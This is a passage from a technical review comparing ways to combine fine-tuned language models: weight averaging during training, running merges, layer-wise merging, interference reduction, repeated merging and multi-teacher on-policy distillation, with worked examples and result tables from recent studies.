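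3. Replace the current weights θ with βθ_A + (1 − β)θ. The default β is ½.
4. Continue training and repeat the average after each further fraction p, and once at the end.
5. Use the result as θ_A for the next task.

With p = 0.25, the method averages four times per task. With p = 1, it averages only at the end, as WiSE-FT does.

SFA resembles an older method that penalises the squared distance from the old weights. Adding (c/2)‖θ − θ_A‖² to the new task's loss changes a training step with learning rate η to

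θ ← (1 − ηc)θ + ηcθ_A − η∇L_B(θ).

If SFA averaged after every step, with a learning rate of α, each step would be

θ ← (1 − β)θ + βθ_A − (1 − β)α∇L_B(θ).

The two updates are identical if β = ηc and α = η/(1 − ηc). In practice, SFA averages only a few times and moves the weights much further each time, so it only approximates the penalty. SFA also uses less memory, because it needs the old weights only when it averages instead of at every step.

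In the two-weight example, continued training with the penalty gives a lower loss than averaging. Training on A sets the weights to (1, 0). Training on B with the penalty and c = √10 then moves them to (0.76, 0.76). The loss there is 0.58 on each task, compared with 1.375 for the average of the two specialists and 0.455 for joint training. The penalty works well because B's loss is steep in w₂, so B's gradient overcomes the pull back towards 0. B's loss hardly depends on w₁, so the pull keeps that weight close to 1, the best value for A.

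SFA with β = ½ gets only part of this benefit, because the final average halves B's change to w₂. Suppose each round of training between averages moves w₂ 95% of the way to its best value for B, but w₁ only 26% of the way. After a few rounds, the loss is 0.33 on A and 1.63 on B. A single average at the end could also keep A's loss at 0.33 by giving more weight to the old model, but B's loss would then be 3.13. If B's loss curved equally in both weights, continued training would have no such advantage, and β would only set the compromise between the tasks.

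Kleiman and colleagues tested SFA on two sequences of 20 image tasks, each with about five classes of food or everyday objects. SFA did about as well as replay with old examples making up 5–10% of the training data. It worked best when it averaged after 96% or 98% of the training on each task and again at the end. Averaging earlier probably interrupted the learning of the new task too soon, so with images, stronger protection against forgetting did make the model learn the new task less well.

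The balance was better in language models, which learned the new domains faster. Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 2.8B were trained on maths and then law. More frequent averaging preserved more maths skill with little loss in law, and results at p = 0.25 were comparable to replay. Task arithmetic and TIES failed to keep the maths skill. Averaging only once, at the end, with different values of β did no better than SFA and often did worse. SFA fell behind replay when Pythia learned code after maths and law.

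Kleiman and colleagues also compared SFA with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights more heavily, and with the plain distance penalty. SFA had the best trade-off and EWC the worst. But they tested a small network that learned to recognise even digits and then odd ones, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

### Adding each new task to a running merge

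Another option is to train a specialist for each new task and merge it into the model in use. Let M₀ be the base model and w the share given to each new specialist θₖ. The running merge is

Mₖ = (1 − w)Mₖ₋₁ + wθₖ.

Repeated merging can remove nearly all of the first task's vector, even though no training overwrites it. If every specialist starts from the base model and each merge gives the new specialist weight w, task i's vector has a coefficient of w(1 − w)ᵏ⁻ⁱ after k tasks. With w = ½ and ten tasks, the merged model keeps 50% of the newest task's vector and 0.1% of the first. With w = 0.1 and 20 tasks, it keeps 10% of the newest and 1.4% of the first. Setting w = 1/k at the kth merge treats all tasks equally, but after 20 tasks only 5% of each vector remains.

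Starting each specialist from the latest merge avoids this dilution. The new specialist is then Mₖ₋₁ + δₖ, where δₖ is the change from training on the new task, and the formula becomes

Mₖ = Mₖ₋₁ + wδₖ.

Later training can still undo the first task's change, even though later merges no longer shrink it. In the two-weight example with w = ½, merging A's specialist puts the model at (0.5, 0). If training on B again stops after closing only 26% of the gap in w₁, the next merge leaves w₁ at 0.25 if B's specialist started from the base model and at 0.44 if it started from the merge. If training on B runs until the loss stops falling, B's specialist reaches (0, 1) from either start, and the merge leaves w₁ at 0.25.

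*How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (Udandarao, Roth and colleagues, 2024) compared these options on a CLIP model that learned 20 tasks built from 41 datasets. The overall score was the geometric mean of the model's average on those tasks and its average on 22 other datasets, which tested how much general ability it kept. Training every specialist from the base model and merging them all at the end scored at most 54.6, and the choice of merging method made little difference. Ordinary sequential training with replay scored 59.1.

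Adding replay to the specialists' training raised the merged score to 58.2, and giving later specialists more weight raised it further to 58.9. With replay, later specialists train on more of the old tasks, which may be why weighting them more heavily helped. The remaining gap to sequential training is within the normal variation between runs.

A running average of the model weights gave the best balance between learning new tasks and keeping general ability. The average was both the model in use and the starting point for training the next specialist. Its results relative to sequential training improved as models got larger. In the largest model, which had 1.4 billion weights, this method learned the new tasks about as well as sequential training and kept at least as much general ability.

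The evidence for sequences of 100 tasks is inconsistent. Udandarao and colleagues rank the same strategy first in the main text, but in an appendix they report that starting each specialist from the base model did best. They explain that the running start learned more but lost too much general ability. This is plausible because its changes accumulate with every task, while the coefficients of specialists trained from the base model never add up to more than 1. Udandarao and colleagues also reused the value of w that suited 20 tasks, and a smaller value might have worked better.

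### Different weights for different layers

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, choose the proportions separately for each layer. Their method selects a small set of typical examples from the new task, runs them through both the old and new models, and measures how similar the hidden states are. The old model gets more weight in layers where the two are similar. The similarity s lies between 0 and 1, and a softmax turns it into the old model's share,

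eˢ/(eˢ + e).

The old model therefore always gets between 27% and 50%, even if the new task has completely changed a layer.

They trained Llama 2 7B on sentiment (SST-2), reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), medical questions (MedMCQA), English–French translation (IWSLT) and school reading exams (RACE), in that order. These are the scores after the last task, in percent:

| Method | SST-2 | SQuAD 2.0 | MedMCQA | IWSLT | RACE | Mean |
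|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 14.8 | 68.1 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 86.2 | 48.7 |
| EWC | 67.4 | 64.8 | 39.7 | 33.5 | 87.3 | 58.6 |
| RECALL | 80.6 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 43.1 | 89.0 | 62.3 |

RECALL hardly weakened the learning of new tasks. Scores measured right after learning each task averaged 71.2 with RECALL, 71.5 with sequential fine-tuning and 72.4 with EWC. By the end of the sequence, scores on the first four tasks had fallen by an average of 11 points with RECALL, 28 with sequential fine-tuning and 17 with EWC.

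Almost all of RECALL's advantage over sequential fine-tuning comes from SST-2, though. On the other four tasks, RECALL averages 57.7 and sequential fine-tuning 57.2, and RECALL is worse on SQuAD 2.0 and MedMCQA. SST-2 has only two possible answers, so the sequentially trained model's score of 14.8 is far below what guessing would give. That model may have started answering with the letters A to D, as RACE requires, in which case RECALL mainly preserved the answer format. Wang and colleagues tested only one order of tasks, so it's unclear how general the result is.

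### Merging newly learned facts

Merging was much less successful when the new material consisted of detailed facts. In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a 14-billion-weight model to memorise a collection of documents. A separate language model then queries this memory model for information. They split a set of books and film scripts into halves, trained a memory model on each half and merged the two models.

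Training on each half of the data took about 24 GPU-hours, so the merging approach took about 48 in total. Training on the first half and then retraining on everything when the second half arrived took about 72. The gap grows with the number of updates. For ten collections of the same size, the estimated totals are 240 GPU-hours for merging and 1,320 for retraining each time.

The table gives accuracy on questions about the stories, in percent, with two different models asking the questions:

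| Memory | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 26.6 |
| Merged model | 15.8 | 34.5 |
| Model trained on both halves | 26.9 | 53.6 |

The merge kept 49% of the gain from the jointly trained memory with Qwen and 29% with Gemini. Even these figures may be optimistic, because they come from the best of 14 merges, which Quek and colleagues picked using the same questions. That merge used TIES and kept 30% of the changes. The worst, a SLERP merge, scored 7.9% with Qwen.

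Quek and colleagues conclude that the merged memory still beats every method that retrieves passages from the documents. That is true with Gemini but not with Qwen, where two retrieval methods scored 20.6% and 21.4%. They also argue that merging can't cause the forgetting seen in sequential training, since neither memory model trains on the other's data. But the merged model still lost much of what joint training retained, so merging causes losses of its own. They did not test continuing to train the first memory model on the second half of the data, which would be a useful comparison and would also take about 48 GPU-hours.

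### Refusing harmful requests

Fine-tuning can weaken a language model's refusal of harmful requests along with its other abilities. Averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with those of a base model that refuses reliably moves them back towards refusal, but averaging with a model that has stopped refusing has the opposite effect.

The effect can be abrupt because a model either refuses or complies. Suppose that on some harmful request, the base model scores refusal 4 points above compliance and the fine-tuned model scores it 2 points below. If the scores change linearly with α, the gap is 4 − 6α, so the averaged model refuses until α reaches 0.67. If the fine-tuned model instead scored refusal 8 points below compliance, the averaged model would stop refusing at α = 0.33. An averaged model that regains most refusals may therefore still comply with the harmful requests where fine-tuning weakened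 refusal most.

The 2025 MergeBench results show that a merge can spread such damage even when it includes a safety specialist. Merging the Llama 3.1 8B specialists with task arithmetic gave a safety score 12 points lower than plain averaging did, probably because task arithmetic also added more of the other four specialists' changes.

Those merges don't show whether averaging a fine-tuned model with its own base restores lost refusals. Lyu and colleagues tested instruction following but not refusal, and a model can get better at following instructions without getting better at refusing harmful ones. Hitit and colleagues' merges included models edited to stop refusing, but the benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, so a merged model could improve on all of them and still comply with more harmful requests.

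## Does further training do better than merging alone?

In several recent studies, further training recovered most of what a merge had lost. A team can train before the merge to make the specialist models interfere less, alternate between training and merging, or use the specialist models to correct the merged model afterwards. All three need data and compute that a plain merge doesn't.

### Preparing specialists for the merge

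Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to limit a specialist's effect on other tasks. In *Learning Not To Interfere*, adding the task vectors of seven other image specialists, in full, to a CLIP model that reads house numbers lowered its accuracy from 97.6% to 41.0%.

Linearised fine-tuning has to be in place from the start, but the method in this paper, Resolving Interference (RI), adjusts specialists that are already trained. For each specialist, it minimises

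KL(specialist ‖ adjusted model) on the specialist's own task + c · KL(base model ‖ adjusted model) on the other tasks.

The first term preserves what the specialist learned, and the second pulls its predictions on other tasks back towards the base model's. Together they turn the two conditions for weight disentanglement into training targets. RI needs inputs from every task but no labels. The value of c is normally 1.

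In the earlier three-feature example, half of task A's inputs activate only the first feature and half only the second. Suppose all of task B's inputs activate the second and third features together, and the correct output is 1 for each. Training from zero gives B's specialist the weights (0, 0.5, 0.5), which changes the output on half of A's inputs by 0.5. RI can move the weights to (0, 0, 1), which gives the same output on B's inputs without changing the output on any of A's.

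If B's inputs activated only the second feature, no weights would minimize both terms at once. With squared error instead of KL divergence and c = 1, RI would shrink B's weight from 1 to ⅔, which would make B worse and still harm A somewhat.

After the adjustment, adding the seven other task vectors lowered accuracy on house numbers only to 94.9%. The table gives average scores for merges of five instruction-tuned MergeBench specialists, before and after RI:

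| Merging method | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Gemma 2 9B, before | Gemma 2 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 65.1 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| TIES | 64.7 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| TSV-Merge | 66.0 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 72.1 |
| AdaMerging | 58.4 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 71.9 |
| AdaRank | 62.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 | 70.1 |
| Separate specialists | 66.5 | – | 68.6 | – |

After RI, the merges beat the specialists on average, but they can still score lower on individual skills. On Llama, every merge scored at least 89 on safety, with or without RI, compared with 84.6 for the safety specialist. These high safety scores raise the average and hide losses on other skills. For example, task arithmetic still scored only 55.1 on instruction following after RI, compared with the specialist's 60.8.

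On image tasks, RI improved accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons. With 20 tasks and the smallest CLIP model, it raised TSV-Merge's accuracy from 76.6% to 82.1% but left Iso-CTS's unchanged.

The main results use unlabelled test inputs for the adjustment, which probably makes only a small difference. In a check with eight image tasks, RI raised TSV-Merge's accuracy from 85.4% to 88.7% with test images, 88.0% with validation images and 87.0% with unrelated ImageNet photos. *Resolving Interference (RI)*, by Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, reports gains of up to 3.8% using only such unrelated data, but it appears to be an earlier version of the same paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

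With 20 image tasks, the adjustment took 9.4 minutes per specialist on one GPU, or just over three hours for all of them, plus the time to store the reference predictions. The adjustment also needs inputs from every other task, which may be a bigger obstacle. Adding a task changes the second term for every existing specialist, so ideally the team would adjust them all again.

### Training and merging in turns

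In *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) split training into five rounds. In each round, every specialist starts from the latest merged model, trains on its own task and goes into the next merge. The total number of training updates is the same as when the specialists are merged only once, at the end.

The two-weight example shows why this can help. If each specialist takes only one gradient step per round, averaging them gives

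½[(θ − η∇L_A) + (θ − η∇L_B)] = θ − (η/2)(∇L_A + ∇L_B),

which is a step of joint training. If each specialist instead trains until its loss stops falling, A's specialist returns to (1, 0) and B's to (0, 1) in every round, so the average is always (0.5, 0.5) and repetition achieves nothing.

Most real training falls in between. Suppose each round closes 95% of the gap in the weight that matters more to a task and 26% of the gap in the other, as in the earlier example of averaging during training. After five rounds, the merged weights are (0.78, 0.78) and the loss on each task is 0.55, compared with 1.375 for a single merge of fully trained specialists and 0.455 for joint training.

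Im and colleagues trained four language models with 2 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, maths, multilingual understanding and safety, with 1,000 examples for each. They compared merging once with merging five times, using task arithmetic, DARE, TIES and consensus merging. Average retention was higher with five merges in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by about 8 percentage points overall. The exception was TIES on Qwen3 4B, where retention fell from 110.8% to 108.7%.

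Further training didn't always improve every skill. With task arithmetic on Llama 3.2 3B, it raised average retention from 70.6% to 85.7%, but retention fell from 58% to 38% on instruction following and from 112% to 88% on safety. The average also counts three multilingual tests separately, so multilingual ability makes up half of it. Giving the four skills equal weight reduces the gain from 15 points to 6.

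Im and colleagues also propose METIS, which gives more weight to the specialists whose loss fell most in the latest round, because the previous merge did worst on those tasks. METIS had the highest average on all four models. They also offer a theorem in support of repeated merging, but the proof sketch compares upper bounds on the two losses, and a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss.

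Repeated merging lets each team keep its data private, because the teams exchange only weights. But they have to coordinate their training and start each round from the same merged model, so someone who downloads finished specialist models can't use this method.

### Letting the specialists correct the merged model

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation trains one student model with several specialists as its teachers:

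1. Choose a starting point for the student, such as the base model or a merge of the specialists.
2. Draw prompts from every domain and have the student answer them.
3. Give each answer to the specialist for that domain. The specialist doesn't write anything, but computes how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token at every point in the student's answer.
4. Change the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's, leaving the specialists unchanged.
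5. Repeat with new answers from the updated student.

Let h be a prompt together with the part of the answer written so far. If p is the student's distribution over the next token and q is the specialist's, the loss at that point is the reverse KL divergence,

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v | h) log [p(v | h) / q(v | h)],

where v runs over the vocabulary. A common version averages this loss over all the tokens in the batch of answers. If the student is split 50–50 between two tokens and the specialist 90–10, the loss is 0.51. It reaches zero when the student also gives them 90% and 10%.

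"Reverse" means that the loss weights each token by the student's probability of writing it, so it mainly penalizes tokens that the student is likely to write and the specialist is not.

SFT on the specialists' answers teaches the student only about situations the specialists get into, whereas this method also covers the student's own mistakes. It gives feedback on every token, while RL often gives one reward for a whole answer. The training-free version by Yang, Fan and colleagues, described earlier, replaces the gradient steps with a formula.

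### Fifty updates after a plain merge

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, tested whether further training does better than merging alone on Qwen3-VL-30B, which reads images and text. They used five specialists, one for each of these domains: science and maths problems; general questions about images; documents and charts; locating items on a computer screen; and spatial questions of the kind a robot faces. Every specialist's training ended with RL on its own domain.

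They merged the specialists with equal weights, after thinning the task vectors with DARE, and then trained the merged model for 50 updates with 512 prompts each. The table gives average scores on 19 benchmarks:

| Model | Science and maths | General images | Documents | Screens | Spatial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.3 | 58.2 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 64.7 | 59.7 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 51.5 | 65.9 |
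| Equal-weight merge | 67.5 | 62.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 54.3 | 67.6 |
| Merge after 50 updates | 71.0 | 64.9 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 57.1 | 69.8 |
| Best specialist for each domain | 72.9 | 66.4 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 56.0 | 70.9 |

Before further training, the merged model was behind the specialist in each area, by 5.4 points in science and maths, 4.1 on general images, 2.6 on documents, 2.7 on screens and 1.7 on spatial questions. Distillation reduced the first four gaps to between 1.4 and 1.9 points and put the merged model 1.1 points ahead of the spatial specialist. Other specialists had scored higher than the spatial one on two of the four spatial benchmarks, and the merged model kept some of that skill.

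Merging alone closed 74% of the gap between the base model and the best specialists, and 50 updates of further training raised this to 92%. Training for 200 updates didn't help further.

The starting point mattered more than the details of the distillation. Starting from the base model instead of the merge gave an average score of 66.5 after 50 updates and 67.7 after 200, about what the merge scored before training. Tuning the merge coefficients raised the merge's score before training to 68.5, but after 50 updates the tuned and equal-weight merges both scored 69.8. Training on fixed answers from the specialists gave 68.6, so just over half of the 2.2-point gain came from training on answers the student wrote itself.

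The comparison with joint fine-tuning is biased towards the merge, because all the specialists had RL and the joint model had none. Two of the specialists had also started from models fine-tuned on several domains, so the merge included the results of some joint training. One of them, the document specialist, averaged 68.4 on its own, slightly above the merge. After 50 more updates, it averaged 69.7.

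Chang and colleagues repeated the test with four specialists, each trained only on its own domain. In this test, the merged model was the better starting point for further training, and after 100 updates it led the strongest specialist by 1.4 points.

### When the merge recovers less

Merging text specialists can leave a much larger gap for further training to close. In *P²-MOPD*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used equal weights to merge specialists for medicine, law, finance and instruction following. Averaged over the four domains, the merge closed 43% of the gap between the base model and the specialists on Qwen3 4B and 32% on Qwen3 1.7B. By the same measure, the merge by Chang and colleagues closed 67%. The studies differ in model size, type of input and training, and it's unclear which of these explains the difference.

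Learning better merge coefficients helped less than training all the weights. Wang and colleagues used feedback from the specialists to learn separate coefficients for each weight matrix, about 1,000 in the larger model. This raised the share of the gap closed to only 53% and 49%. Ordinary distillation that started from the merged model and trained all the weights reached 83% and 81%.

However, distillation also caused forgetting. When the 1.7B student started from the base model, its accuracy on medical questions fell from 44.1% to 5.2%, even though one of its teachers was a medical specialist that scored 59.0%. When the student started from the merged model, its accuracy fell only slightly, from 50.7% to 48.9%.

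Their own method, P²-MOPD, trains the weights and the merge coefficients together, so the student can adjust how much of each task vector it contains while it learns. It raised accuracy on the medical questions to 57.2% and closed 95% of the average gap on both models. With ordinary distillation, the weights had barely moved along the medical task vector. Training the weights with only the medical coefficients gave almost the same result as training them with all the coefficients.

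Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had similar difficulties at a larger scale in *Branch and Consolidate*. They used extensive SFT followed by RL to train six specialists from a company model built on Qwen3.6-35B. The specialists' skills ranged from instruction following to business tasks that require using tools over several turns.

| Model | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|
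| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Plain average | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Ordinary distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Their method, main stage | 73.36 | 91.3% |
| Their method, after refinement | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Specialists | 73.67 | 100% |

TIES beat ordinary distillation in this comparison, so further training isn't always better than merging. Reporting results as a percentage of the specialists' gain makes small differences look large, because the specialists improved on the starting model by only 3.6 points. TIES preserved 42% of that gain and so reached 97% of the specialists' average score.

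Liang and colleagues argue that distillation is harder when the specialists differ greatly from the student. They compared each model's 32 most likely tokens at the same point in an answer. The starting model shared 69–86% of these with the specialists, depending on the skill. Merging raised the range to 75–88%, which gave the student more useful feedback.

The method first averages the starting model and all six specialists. It then trains this merged model, the student, on prompts that a specialist answers correctly and the starting model doesn't, and later repeats the ones that the student still gets wrong. Each specialist counts equally in the loss, however long its answers are. A frozen copy of the merged model acts as a seventh teacher to keep the student from drifting too far from it.

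Removing any of these parts made the result worse. The share of the gain fell from 91% to 71% when training didn't start from the merged model, to 77% with random prompts, and to 61% without the frozen copy. It also fell to 61% when every token counted equally, as in the loss that Chang and colleagues used successfully. Answers in this study averaged 1,100 tokens for one skill and 5,500 for another, so weighting tokens equally gives skills with longer answers much more influence.

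After the main stage, the student still scored well below the general reasoning specialist. The refinement step averaged that specialist into the student again and trained the student for 10 more updates. Its general reasoning score rose from 76.8 to 78.9, while its business understanding and domain reasoning scores each fell by almost a point.

Four of the six skills were tested only on internal benchmarks, so these results are hard to check. But Liang and colleagues also tested their method on public data, using five specialist versions of a 4B Qwen3 model. The method preserved 97.5% of the specialists' gain, compared with 26.1% for a plain average and 71.0% for ordinary distillation.

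### A comparison with joint RL

Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, compared merging, joint RL and distillation on models that control simulated robots. The 9-billion-weight models look at camera images and call tools, such as one that moves the arm. One specialist worked at a tabletop and the other in kitchens. These are the success rates, in percent:

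| Method | Tabletop | Kitchen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the specialists | 58.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 |
| Joint SFT | 62.4 | 36.4 | 49.4 |
| Joint SFT, then SFT on the specialists' successes | 64.4 | 40.0 | 52.2 |
| Joint SFT, then joint RL | 65.8 | 46.4 | 56.1 |
| Separate specialists | 71.0 | 42.8 | 56.9 |
| Joint SFT, then distillation | 72.9 | 44.8 | 58.9 |

Adding the full task vectors (λ = 1) gave an average of only 24.2%. Each specialist had gone through its own SFT and six rounds of RL, so the changes to the weights may have been too large to add.

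Distillation beat joint RL by the most on long tabletop tasks, succeeding 41.5% of the time compared with 28.5%. If a robot completes several steps correctly and then fails at the last one, the reward in joint RL only records the failure, while distillation can still get useful feedback from the specialist on the earlier steps. Joint RL did slightly better in the kitchen, where the specialist was weaker, perhaps because joint RL can learn strategies that the specialist hasn't learned.

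Distillation's 11.6-point lead over plain averaging is convincing, but the smaller differences are less so. Liu and colleagues report a single training run for each method. The distilled model's average rose from 55.1% after the seventh round of training to 58.9% after the eighth, a larger change than its final lead over either joint RL or the specialists.

### What two developers chose

Cohere's developers built Command A by merging separately trained specialists, with the 1.8% average drop mentioned earlier. DeepSeek's developers also trained separate specialists, using fine-tuning and RL, but combined them mainly through on-policy distillation, distilling more than ten of them into a single student model (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

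According to *DeepSeek-V4*, distillation in practice avoids the drop in performance often seen with weight merging or mixed RL, but the description of the method gives no measurements to support this. The two companies used different specialists and tests, so their reports don't show which approach would have worked better for either of them.

Distillation at this scale takes considerable engineering. Storing every specialist's probabilities for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens would take too much space, so DeepSeek's system stores the specialists' last hidden states and recomputes the probabilities from them. The developers compare whole distributions because estimating the difference from only the token the student chose often made training unstable. In a test by Chang and colleagues within one software framework, the single-token estimate raised the merge's score by 0.5 points,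 compared with 1.7 to 2.0 when the loss used at least the 16 most likely tokens.

### Counting the whole cost

The 50 updates by Chang and colleagues took 89 GPU-hours on H200s. Liang and colleagues used 550 GPU-hours on H100s for the main stage and 35 for the refinement. These figures don't include training the specialists, which both merging and distillation require.

For SFT, He and colleagues found that training five specialists takes about as much compute as training one joint model. Suppose, for illustration, that each specialist takes 200 GPU-hours, joint training takes 200 per skill and distillation takes 90:

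| Approach | Five skills | Adding a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 1,000, plus scoring trial merges | 200, plus scoring trial merges |
| Merge, then distillation | 1,090 | 290 |
| Joint training | 1,000 for each data mix tried | 1,200 for each data mix tried |

In this example, merging saves nothing on the first five skills if the first joint data mix works, but it saves a lot when the team adds a skill later or has to try several mixes. Distillation adds 9% to the initial cost and requires the team to keep the specialists and prompts from every domain. Distillation can also reduce the tuning that merging needs, since Chang and colleagues got the same final score without searching for merging coefficients.

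With RL, joint training can take less compute overall, as it did in *To Mix or To Merge*. In the robotics comparison, joint RL and distillation used the same number of simulated attempts after the joint SFT, but distillation also needed attempts to train the two specialists. If all the rounds were the same size, distillation used 28 rounds of simulation including that training, counting each domain separately, while joint RL used 16. Joint RL might have caught up if it had also run for 28 rounds.
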